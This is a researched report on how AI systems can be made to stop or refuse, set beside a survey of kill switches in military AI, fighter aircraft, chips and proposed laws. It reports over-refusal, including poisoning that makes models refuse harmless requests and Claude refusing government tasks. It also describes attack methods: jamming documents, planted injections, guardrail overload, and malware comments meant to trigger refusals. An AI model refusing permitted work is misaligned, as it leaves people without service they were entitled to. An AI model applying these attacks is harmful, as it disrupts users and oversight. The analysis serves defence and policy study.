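Experiments on retrieval systems show that a model's training can also lead it to stop answering. These systems find documents relevant to a question and pass them to a language model, which writes the answer. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) showed that one planted document could make such a system decline a question it had previously answered. In the main tests, on six fairly small models, this "jamming" blocked between 28 and 73 per cent of the questions, depending on the model and the setting. A business owner might use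 it to keep bad reviews out of AI summaries. Jamming is harder to notice than a false answer because a refusal contains nothing to fact-check.

Shafran and colleagues then tested two methods of training models to resist prompt injection, using three models and 20 questions. Before the training, planted instructions to refuse typically succeeded on 40 to 70 per cent of the questions. After training with SecAlign, they succeeded on at most 10 per cent, and attack documents that contained no instructions succeeded on at most 20 per cent. Training with StruQ protected two of the three models against planted instructions but mostly made the attack documents without instructions more effective.

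A website's halt message is also an instruction planted in material the model reads, so training like SecAlign would probably make a model ignore the defender's message along with the attacker's. On balance, this would benefit the owner of a useful agent, but it would hurt anyone relying on halt messages to stop malicious agents.

The jamming methods of 2024 have become less effective. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, found that the optimised documents of Shafran's team now block only 20 to 25 per cent of questions on GPT-5.2. A cruder method that relied on explicit malicious instructions blocked less than 6 per cent. Their own method blocked between 68.5 and 94.5 per cent, depending on the set of questions. Its documents make an innocent question look dangerous or legally risky, so the model refuses to answer without being told to. The method still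 blocked 68 to 76 per cent of questions when a filter screened new documents for injected instructions.

The new method thus presents the model with a false hazard, whereas KILLBENCH uses a forged order. Training a model to ignore orders from strangers does not protect it against their false claims of danger.

The attack also works across models from different companies. Documents prepared with Meta's small Llama model stopped OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from answering 83 per cent of one set of questions. Li and colleagues attribute this to companies teaching their models similar rules about what to refuse. Similar safety training is therefore a common cause of failure, so an owner who takes a vote among three companies' models will get less protection than three independent channels would give.

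Safety training seems to create the weakness as a side effect. According to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), harmful examples in the training data also contain harmless wording, and the model learns to associate that wording with refusal too. In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) found that harmful text among the retrieved documents can make a model refuse a harmless question. They reduced these refusals by adjusting the model's internal activity as it answered, and the model still refused requests it should refuse.

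In the 2024 experiments, the model that one benchmark ranked most trustworthy was also the easiest to jam. But that comparison covered only three small models, and other safety rankings matched the results less well, so the experiments don't show that safer models are always easier to block.

An attacker using either team's method has to guess each question and get a separate document for it into the collection. This is practical for hiding one embarrassing fact, but disabling a whole service would take an enormous number of documents.

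### Filters and guardrails turned against users

Many services also run a separate safety filter that checks requests before the main model answers. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) tried to make such filters reject harmless requests by adding a short string to each one. Llama Guard 3, a filter from Meta, rejected over 97 per cent of the altered requests. The attack succeeded less than 16 per cent of the time against GPT-4o, whose internal workings the team could not inspect. Each version of Llama Guard was easier to fool than the one before, perhaps because its developers had focused more on catching harmful requests than on avoiding false alarms.

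This attack requires altering the software that prepares the victim's requests. Anyone who can do that could also disable the software, so the main advantage of using the filter is stealth. The AI appears overcautious to the victim, who may blame the company that runs it. Zhang and colleagues tested two existing defences. Both weakened the attack, but the filter then caught fewer than 30 per cent of the requests it should have blocked.

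An attacker who can tamper with a model's training can make it refuse requests without altering anyone's software. With 20 poisoned examples, the same team made GPT-3.5 refuse 78 per cent of harmless requests that contained an innocuous phrase, although GPT-4o refused only 12.5 per cent. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes a narrower attack in which the model refuses only harmless requests on certain topics or from certain groups of users, such as lawyers, and otherwise behaves normally. An owner who tests the model on ordinary questions could easily miss these refusals.

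Agents have since adopted a more sophisticated filter, a second language model called a guardrail. Before each action, the guardrail reads what the agent has seen and what it plans to do, then allows or blocks the action. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that two widely used coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, approve actions automatically in this way. The agent has to wait for each decision, so an attacker can stop it by keeping the guardrail busy.

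The team planted text that made guardrails produce 13 to 63 times as much analysis as usual, whereas older methods of overloading language models achieved at most 1.2 times. In tests with complete agents, the delay increased up to 148-fold. At that rate, a check that normally takes two seconds would take almost five minutes. When several agents shared a guardrail, one poisoned document could delay the others because their requests had to wait in the queue.

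The owner can set a time limit on the guardrail's check, but must then decide what the agent does when time runs out. If the agent goes ahead, the attacker can bypass the guardrail, and if it stops, the attacker can halt it. Choosing between fail-safe and fail-secure locks involves the same decision, except that here the attacker controls when the failure happens. A more capable guardrail doesn't necessarily help, since Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models can follow the planted text more faithfully and take longer.

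A sensible compromise might be to let an agent whose guardrail has timed out take only low-risk actions, so that it could read a file, for example, but not delete one or send money. An attacker could then delay the agent's important work but not use the delay to get a dangerous action approved.

### Malware that tries to make its analysts refuse

These attacks took place in laboratories, but at least one criminal group has tried something similar. In June 2026 the security company Socket described Hades, malware that spreads through shared software packages that programmers use in their own code. SecurityWeek reports that investigators found 471 malicious files and packages in the wider campaign.

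Some of the infected files begin with a comment, which the computer skips when it runs the program. The comment contains fake instructions to an AI system and text about nuclear and biological weapons. According to the analysis quoted in Schneier's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026), the comment is aimed at security tools that pass the start of a file to a language model without marking that text as untrusted. The model may refuse to continue before it reaches the malicious code. Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* describes this as triggering the scanners' "safety failsafes".

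There is little evidence of how often the trick works. *Hackers use nuclear weapon prompts to bypass AI safety systems* (2026), a second-hand account from the Azerbaijani news agency Report, says that Anthropic's Claude stopped its analysis in a test. The analysis that Schneier quotes says the trick may work on poorly designed tools but doesn't fool conventional methods, such as searching for known patterns or watching what a program does. Check Point's *AI Evasion* describes an earlier, failed attempt in which malware contained text meant to persuade an AI analyst that the code was harmless, rather than to halt the analysis.

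A refusal helps the attacker only if the security tool then lets the file through. The tool's owner can prevent this by sending every refused file to a person or to a conventional scanner. The scanner is the better choice when there are too many files for people to check. But if refused files are held back, someone could delay the release of a competitor's harmless package by adding text that triggers a refusal.

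Hades shows that attackers know about this weakness and think it worth writing a few lines of text to exploit. Neither Hades nor the experiments can show how many deployed systems would stop. Companies often combine a model with filters, conventional software and human staff, which the experiments mostly left out. They also replace their models quickly, and as the jamming results show, a new model can resist an old attack and still be vulnerable to a new one. The success rates are good evidence that the weakness is real and has lasted through several generations of models, but they are poor estimates of the risk to any particular service.

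### Taking stop commands outside the model

If a model can't tell who wrote a piece of text, the natural remedy is to keep stop commands away from the model. The authority would sign each command with a cryptographic key. The ordinary software that runs the agent would check the command's signature and time, then cut off the model's access to its tools. Text on a web page could not imitate a stop command, because the software would not accept commands from there. A malicious agent also could not avoid a shutdown by arguing against it, because the model would have no part in the decision.

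*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* makes a related proposal for an authenticated channel through which a website could tell agents what they may do. It calls halt messages a stopgap until such a channel exists. The team did not build or test the channel. It also left out switches that don't depend on persuading the model, such as a shutdown by the company that serves it or a gate on each tool use, and it notes that no benchmark yet compares all these methods. For now, the best evidence on authenticated stop commands comes from other machines. The German smart-meter gateways, for example, show why the software must check the time as well as the signature.

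The remedy works best for an owner who wants to be able to stop the agent. A criminal who runs an agent on their own computer can delete the check, much as users could have defeated the Clipper chip. To stop such an agent, the authority needs a control that the criminal can't reach. If the model runs on a company's servers, the company can cut off the agent's access. But some models, including the one without safety training in KILLBENCH, can be downloaded and run privately by anyone. A website could still block every agent that lacks valid credentials, though this would also block legitimate agents whose owners had not obtained them.

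False hazards remain a problem, because a guardrail has to read untrusted material to judge whether it is dangerous. Limiting the scope of the stop is more promising here. A retrieval system that finds a worrying document could set it aside and answer from the others instead of refusing. Retrieving more documents is not enough, because although this weakened the 2024 jamming attack, the 2026 version became more effective as the number of documents grew.

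### Whose order an agent should obey

Research on corrigibility studies whether an agent would let people switch it off. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* cites *The Off-Switch Game*, a 2017 paper by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues. In this game, a robot is considering an action but doesn't know how much a human would value it. The robot can act immediately, or wait and give the human a chance to switch it off.

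Suppose the action has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −30. Acting immediately is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average. If the robot waits, and the human switches it off only when the action would be harmful, the average is 0.8 × 10 = 8. The robot therefore serves the human better by leaving the off switch enabled, because the human can tell whether the action would be harmful and the robot can't.

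The game has only one human, so nobody else can press the switch. An adversary is easy to add. Let f be the chance that an adversary stops a good action, and p the chance that the robot misses or rejects a genuine order to stop a bad one. The average value of waiting becomes

value = 8(1 − f) − 6p

If the robot obeys everyone (p = 0) and an adversary stops 30 per cent of its good actions, waiting is worth 5.6. If the robot requires proof of identity, it keeps out the adversary (f = 0) but also rejects a tenth of genuine orders, and waiting is worth 7.4. Authentication is therefore the better choice with these invented figures. Without it, obeying everyone is still better than ignoring the switch as long as the adversary stops fewer than three-quarters of the good actions. An unprotected stop function can therefore be worth having, as it apparently was on Polish railways.

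An agent that obeys only its rightful principal, the person or organisation entitled to direct it, needs a reliable way to recognise that principal. A language model that sees only text can't do this by itself, because anyone can type the principal's name. Even a model that is willing to obey needs software outside it to verify who is giving the instructions.

This kind of loyalty also conflicts with the purpose of an external kill switch. A malicious agent's principal is normally the person who sent it, not the owner of the website it is attacking. An agent that obeyed only its principal would ignore every message in KILLBENCH, including the justified ones. A website owner or public authority could stop it only if the people who build or host the agent had given them the right to do so, and a key, in advance. A malicious user would then have a reason to choose an agent from someone who had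 refused to grant these.

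## Buyers who reject a supplier's off switch: military AI, fighter aircraft and AI chips

When an army runs a company's AI model, the generals and the company may each believe they have the right to decide when to shut it down. Authentication can't settle this, because the supplier's command would be genuine, as the command to Deye's solar inverters probably was. A buyer who fears such a command has to either limit the supplier's access or buy from someone else.

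In 2025 and 2026, the fear that a supplier could remotely disable its product affected three large purchases. The Pentagon banned Anthropic's models, European politicians asked whether Washington could ground their F-35 fighters, and the Chinese government questioned Nvidia about its AI chips. Nobody has shown that a supplier used a remote switch in any of these cases. Most of the evidence comes from the parties involved, who had reasons to exaggerate or deny the danger.

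### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms of use for the Pentagon always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon did not treat these terms as a danger at first. It cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting and awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

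That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that the law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

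Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, thought the law should set the limits and no supplier should have a veto. On 24 February 2026 he gave Amodei three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, he would either treat the company as a danger to national security and label it a supply-chain risk, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed this ban. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two procurement laws, and the Pentagon told its units to remove the company's products within 180 days.

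Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, gave the reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that the company could try to disable the model or change its behaviour during a military operation. Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security* quotes a March court filing in which the government argued that "Anthropic could attempt to disable its technology" if the company felt the military was crossing its red lines.

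Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes press reports in the court record that connect this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to that use, and Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to prevent it.

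### Shutting down, altering and refusing

The government's argument combined three different powers: shutting down a running model, altering a later version before delivery, and training a model to refuse certain requests.

Anthropic answered the claim about shutdown with a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector business. He stated that the company only provides the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. Once the model is running there, Anthropic can't "access, alter, or shut down" it or see what users type. One safeguard in Claude Gov, the version for national security users, scores requests for risk, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the safeguard can't intervene.

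Anthropic had a strong reason to deny having a switch, since it told the court that the ban could cost it billions of dollars in revenue. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers run the systems, so they were well placed to expose a false denial, and they submitted nothing to contradict Ramasamy. The government's retreat from its original claim is the best evidence in the case that no remote switch exists. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation, but a week later he discussed only the risk from model updates. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

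Anthropic's ordinary customers are in a different position. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can intervene during use, and in June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models from all users after a government order. A foreign ministry that relies on the commercial service therefore has good reason to worry about both the company and the American government.

Anthropic could more realistically alter a later version. According to Ramasamy, it can't patch a Claude model as it would ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which the cloud providers and the Pentagon test before approving. Their approval makes this a 2-of-2 rule, which delays improvements, as Ruter's inspection of bus updates does.

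Testing may not find a well-hidden change to a model. A supplier could in principle train a model to refuse only in a particular war, just as the models in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* refused only on certain topics. The government called this "model poisoning", but conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The government said it trusted Anthropic less, citing the company's criticism in the press.

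Another government statement fits poorly with a fear of poisoned models. The law firm Wiley reports in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* that the Justice Department said one of the two designations would not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a national security system. A supplier bent on sabotage could do great harm through such software. But the department's lawyers may only have been describing the limits of the statute, and they added that the Pentagon could forbid this use in other ways.

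Trained refusals are the only one of the supplier's powers that users had actually encountered. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges in the later appeal noted that restrictions built into Claude had stopped it more than once from doing tasks that government users requested.

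A model can refuse a request without any connection to its supplier, so disconnecting the system from the internet doesn't prevent refusals. For an officer in the middle of an operation, a model that refuses to continue has the same effect as one that has been shut down. But a deployed model doesn't change by itself, so the buyer can test for unwanted refusals in advance and reject a model that has too many.

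The contract could also cause a delay without any technical control. Michael said Anthropic's negotiators had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. The judge in California, Rita Lin, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage rules. Even so, a commander who respected the contract would have had to wait for the call, much as a missile crew waits for an unlock code. This was the Pentagon's most reasonable objection, and the Pentagon could have resolved it by choosing another supplier.

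### Two courts and two laws

On 27 August 2026, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The law at issue covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system or otherwise subvert it. She held that the law concerns covert acts and hacking, and that Anthropic had stated its limits openly. She also found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair hearing.

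Lin did not believe the Pentagon really feared sabotage. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. The government was also discussing work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. Lin emphasised that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers, which Anthropic had never disputed. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) in the parallel case opens with the same point.

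That case concerned the other designation, made under a broader 2018 law, and went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In April the court called the questions "novel and difficult" and refused to suspend the designation. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

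As Bot Mutiny explains, the majority read the 2018 law to cover anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, even with good intentions. Anthropic had said it had no back door or kill switch, but the majority replied that the company shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon can't keep using old systems "trapped in amber". The majority also held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of its views on AI regulation.

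Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should mean something deceptive and subversive, because it appears in the statute beside words such as "sabotage". She warned that under the majority's reading, the next AI supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Sensible arguments support the ruling. Thayer (2026), writing in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for an advocacy group that supports the Pentagon's position, argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. An army that builds its plans around a model does need to know that the next version will do the same work. But every company that trains AI models can change the next version, so this argument gives the Pentagon grounds to exclude any of them. Under the majority's reasoning, a supplier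 can't avoid the label by proving that it has no remote switch.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On 20 November Morse thought the full court would probably take it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Lin's decision removed one designation, but the other remains in force under the appeals court's ruling.

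### The rumour about the F-35

European governments had a similar worry a year earlier about the F-35, an American fighter aircraft. After the United States briefly stopped giving Ukraine weapons and intelligence in March 2025, countries that had ordered the F-35 asked whether Washington could one day disable their aircraft. A spokesman for Hensoldt, a German defence electronics company, told the newspaper *Bild* that the kill switch was "more than just a rumour", but said it would be easier to ground the aircraft through the mission-planning system. Hensoldt makes radars for the Eurofighter, a competing aircraft, and the spokesman gave no technical evidence of a switch.

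The American office that runs the F-35 programme replied, "There is no kill switch." Belgium's chief of defence said the F-35 was not a remote-controlled aircraft, and the Swiss defence ministry said nobody could block its aircraft from outside. All three had an interest in denying that a switch exists, because the programme office wants to sell aircraft and the Belgian and Swiss officials had purchases to defend, but nobody has published evidence of one.

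European air forces can't easily check for themselves whether the F-35 has an off switch. The aircraft runs on more than eight million lines of code, and the United States said in 2009 that it would not give the source code to any partner country. Even with the code, inspectors would need to confirm that it matched the software in the aircraft, and then examine the electronics.

### How dependence can ground an aircraft

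Even without an off switch, the United States could make an ally's F-35s much less useful. The aircraft need spare parts, many of which come from a shared American-controlled pool. They also need software updates and mission data files, which help the aircraft recognise enemy radars and other threats. Specialists prepare most of these files at an air base in Florida. Secure military GPS depends on cryptographic keys that the United States controls.

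Without new mission data, an F-35 can still take off, but it becomes worse at recognising threats as the enemy changes its equipment. Without spare parts, fewer aircraft can fly. If each month without deliveries grounded 5 per cent of the aircraft still flying (an invented figure), about a quarter of the fleet would be grounded after six months and nearly half after a year. The real decline could be faster, because the fleet is short of parts even in normal times. In 2023 the US Government Accountability Office found that only about 55 per cent of American F-35s were fit to fly a mission, and that more than 10,000 components were waiting for repair.

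Iran's experience shows that such pressure can take a long time to work. Iran bought 79 American F-14 fighters before its 1979 revolution, after which the United States stopped supplying parts. It took parts from some aircraft to repair others, smuggled in more parts and made what it could. It flew F-14s throughout its war with Iraq and kept some in service for decades. The F-35 relies far more on software, so an owner cut off from support today might not manage as well.

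If Washington can already ground a European fleet within a year or so by withholding spare parts, a hidden switch would mainly let it do so faster. That speed could decide a week-long war, but it would matter much less in a longer dispute because the ally would know that its parts were going to run out.

A remote switch would also carry a risk that dependence on spare parts doesn't, because Russian hackers who found the switch could use it against the allies and perhaps against American aircraft too. Hackers can't withhold parts that they don't supply. They could attack the computers that manage the parts, but mechanics could work around this for a while. A supplier that wants influence over its customers therefore has good reason to prefer their dependence on its parts to a switch.

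Some buyers have bargained for more independence. In 2006 Britain threatened to leave the F-35 programme unless it could operate and maintain its aircraft without American permission, and it received a promise of "operational sovereignty". Israel got the right to install its own electronics and software. In February 2026 a Dutch defence official, Gijs Tuinman, suggested that European countries could "jailbreak" the F-35's software like an iPhone's if they had to. Even if he was right, they would still need a supply of engine parts.

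The rumour seems to have changed few purchases. Rasmus Jarlov, chairman of the Danish parliament's defence committee, said in March 2025 that he regretted his part in buying the F-35, because he could imagine the United States threatening to disable Denmark's weapons to get Greenland, but Denmark ordered 16 more in October. Spain ruled out the F-35 in the summer of 2025, largely because it wanted to spend its defence money in Europe. Governments that stayed with the F-35 presumably thought they would need American help in a major war anyway, or that changing aircraft would cost too much.

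### Chips that need a licence to run

The United States restricts exports of its best AI chips to China, but smugglers get some of them through. In January 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Secure, Governable Chips* by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, which proposed that chipmakers openly build in controls, including an operating licence that expires. A secure part of the chip would check for a valid, digitally signed licence and would stop or slow the chip if it found none. The licensing authority would stop a smuggled chip by not renewing its licence.

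As with a missile that needs a message to continue, an adversary could stop the chips by preventing renewals. The harm would depend on the timing. If licences lasted 90 days, expiry dates were evenly spread and owners renewed on the last day, an attack that closed the licensing office for nine days would stop a tenth of the chips. If owners renewed 45 days early, the same attack would stop none. But long licences also give a smuggler more time to use the chips before they stop.

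A thief who stole the key that signs licences could issue licences to smuggled chips, which would then keep running when they should stop, but could not use the key to cancel licences that chips already held. Theft of the key that signs the chips' internal software would be more dangerous, because the thief might be able to make every chip reject its licence.

CNAS anticipated objections by arguing that controls on chips did not require secret monitoring or insecure back doors, and that existing security features needed strengthening first. Publishing the design would let outside experts find mistakes before the chips were sold, but it would not reassure a buyer in Beijing, whose main concern is that the American government would decide which licences to renew.

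Later designs are meant to limit the licensing authority's power. Researchers working on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" proposed in 2025 that a protected processor beside the chip could enforce agreed rules, and that changing the rules could require the approval of several parties. If the United States and China both had to approve a change, neither could use it to shut down the other's data centres, but they also couldn't quickly stop each other's dangerous uses. Requiring joint approval also doesn't protect against a secret flaw in the processor.

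### China summons Nvidia

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and asked it to explain the security risks of its H20 chip and provide supporting documents. Nvidia had designed this weaker chip for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator said American lawmakers wanted tracking features in exported chips, and American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. It gave no example of a chip that anyone had disabled.

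China also wanted its companies to use domestic chips, which gave it another reason to discourage purchases of the H20. But its suspicion had some basis. In May Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who once designed chips, had told Reuters that he was preparing a bill under which regulators would require chips to report their location. The bill would also have regulators use a stop function to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up.

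Nvidia denied that its chips had any back door. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the chips did not have kill switches and should not have them. He argued that a switch in the hardware would be "a permanent flaw beyond user control", because hackers could find it and owners could not remove it. He compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake, and cited the Clipper chip as a warning. He accepted features for finding or wiping a lost phone because the phone's owner controls them.

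Nvidia earns money by selling chips in China, so it had commercial reasons both to deny that a switch existed and to oppose a law requiring one. Reber's argument about hackers is still strong against a single command that works on millions of chips. It is weaker against an expiring licence that the chip's maker documents publicly, because that design has no secret backdoor and the chip need not accept a shutdown command. His argument about the owner's consent applies to both designs. A company that smuggles chips would never agree to a control meant to stop smuggled chips, so the authority would have to impose it.

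### Knowing where a chip is

Supporters of the Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in May 2025, reply that finding a chip is different from switching it off. As introduced, the bill would give the commerce department 180 days to require that advanced chips have a location-verification mechanism before export. Exporters would have to tell the government if they learned that a chip had moved to an unauthorised place or that someone had tampered with the mechanism. The bill would not require a way to shut chips down remotely.

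One method of checking a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its own key and returns it, and the server times the round trip. No signal can travel faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets an answer within 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least about 25 milliseconds to answer.

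A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't speed it up, so the chip can appear farther away than it is but not nearer, unless someone steals its key. Delays matter little if the check only produces a report, because an official can ask the owner for an explanation. They would matter much more if a failed check automatically disabled the chip, because an adversary could then shut down a rival's data centre by slowing its network traffic. The delay would be a false hazard, like a cone on a robotaxi.

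In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional monitoring software that could help customers verify where their chips were, and said it contained no kill switch. This supports the claim that location checks can work without remote shutdown. But a customer who is hiding smuggled chips won't install optional software.

Chinese officials can reasonably reply to the bill's supporters that the introduced text also directed the government to study further mechanisms for preventing unauthorised use, some of which could disable chips. Adding a licence check is easier once a chip has a protected identity and reports to an outside server. A government that opposes remote shutdown might therefore want to reject location checks too, even if they are harmless by themselves. A list of a country's AI chips and their locations could also help an enemy choose targets.

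### Why a denial is hard to prove

No single demonstration can prove that a product has no off switch, although a supplier can prove that a switch exists by using it once. Testing also cannot rule out a rare fault. If a model misbehaves on one in a million of the requests it might receive, a buyer who tries 100,000 random requests has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing the fault, and needs about three million for a 95 per cent chance. Random testing could do much worse if a saboteur chose the trigger, because it might be something that no tester would think of. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

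It is easier to show that the supplier can't reach the product than to show that the product has no hidden off switch. The Pentagon could establish this for Claude because it and its contractors control the systems the model runs on, and Ruter did something similar when it tested a bus inside a mountain. Isolation doesn't rule out a hidden timer or a trained refusal, but it prevents the supplier from choosing when the product stops working. It also keeps out anyone who breaks into the supplier's computers. However, the buyer then has to install updates by hand and must trust the supplier again with each one.

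The three buyers worried about stop functions that nobody had used and that may not exist, but they responded differently because their alternatives differed. The Pentagon could ban one AI supplier because it had others. China had domestic chips, though they were less capable. Denmark already flew F-35s and had no comparable European alternative, so it ordered more.

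## What laws, military rules and AI companies require of a shutdown capability

In July 2026, while the Pentagon was still in court over its fear that Anthropic could switch off Claude, two members of Congress proposed requiring every large AI company to keep an off switch. The American military, the European Union and a group of British MPs have written similar requirements, and OpenAI has built a central stop function for its own research. These measures differ in how well they guard against the wrong person stopping a system.

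In the table, H.R. 9917 is the bill in Congress and NC12 is the British MPs' amendment. Both are proposals. The last column covers OpenAI's research systems but not the services it sells.

| | Directive 3000.09 (US military) | EU AI Act | H.R. 9917 | NC12 | OpenAI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may order a stop | Commanders and operators | Overseers whom the user organisation appoints | The company or the Secretary of Homeland Security | The Secretary of State | Safety, security and research teams; sometimes the monitor itself |
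| Protection against false orders | Cybersecurity and anti-tamper design | General resilience against outsiders | No express rule | Secure communication channels | Tampering stops all frontier jobs |
| Graduated | End one attack, or deactivate functions | Halt in a safe state | From slowing down to full shutdown | One AI system or a whole data centre | One job at a time |
| Dependent services | No general rule | Backup plans are one option | Regulator must consider them | No express rule | Customers' services run separately |
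| Rehearsal | Realistic tests and operator training | Training for overseers | No express rule | Regular exercises | Constant test attacks on the containment |
| Review | Senior officials, before use | National regulators | The Secretary, then a federal court | Parliament and the High Court | Internal advisers and a board committee |

### Weapons that operators can deactivate

Directive 3000.09 is the US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input once someone has activated them. The January 2023 version requires designers to give trained operators clear procedures for switching a weapon's functions on and off. The department's ethical principles of February 2020 apply to all its AI, and the "governable" principle requires that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

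The directive also requires engineers to include cybersecurity and protection against tampering, in proportion to the harm that interference could cause. Testers must check that the weapon works as expected against an adversary who adapts and takes realistic countermeasures. Such a test would have caught the weaknesses in American train brakes and German ripple receivers.

One clause requires a weapon to end its attack automatically, or ask the operator before continuing, if it can't finish within the time and area its commander intended. This keeps a delayed weapon from hitting people who arrived after the target left. But an enemy who jams the radio link can block the operator's answer, so the weapon doesn't attack. That is a much smaller loss than a forged self-destruct command would cause, because the owner may still be able to use the weapon again.

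Senior officials review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The deputy defence secretary can waive these reviews for an urgent military need. Waivers are therefore most likely in wartime, when an enemy also has the strongest reason to look for a way to stop the weapon.

### The stop button in European law

The strictest rules in the EU's AI Act cover "high-risk" AI, which includes software that helps keep electricity and water supplies safe. Article 14 requires the maker to let the people overseeing such a system halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The safe state matters because stopping a system in the wrong way can cause an accident, as at Lac-Mégantic. The Act does not apply to military systems.

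Perez's criticism that the Act does not specify who may order the halt is largely right, though Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The organisation still chooses those people, and the Act sets no standard of evidence for ordering a halt.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who exploit weaknesses to alter their use, output or performance. A forged stop command alters a system's performance, so a maker who follows both articles should protect the stop button too, even though Article 15 does not mention it. Technical standards will largely determine how strong that protection has to be.

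These articles were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the standards were late. The new dates would be December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices. The Act generally exempts systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless their makers significantly change the design. A delay therefore increases the number of systems that never have to comply. The slow replacement of old radio equipment suggests that some of these systems will stay in use for a long time.

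### The American bill and its missing clause

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. Congress, would apply to companies that offer an AI system as a service and earn at least $500 million a year from it, if the system took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down completely.

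The power to suspend particular users could prevent a repeat of June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew two models from everybody. The bill's sponsors, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, had this case in mind. Lieu's office complained in a press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut the models down. But a company can suspend the right accounts only if it knows who is using them.

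The Secretary of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules through the cybersecurity agency CISA. The Secretary would have to consider graduated measures, which are slowing the system, restricting what it can do, suspending it, and shutting it down, as well as the option of moving operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. But the Secretary would only have to consider these things, so a rule that required only a full shutdown could still be lawful.

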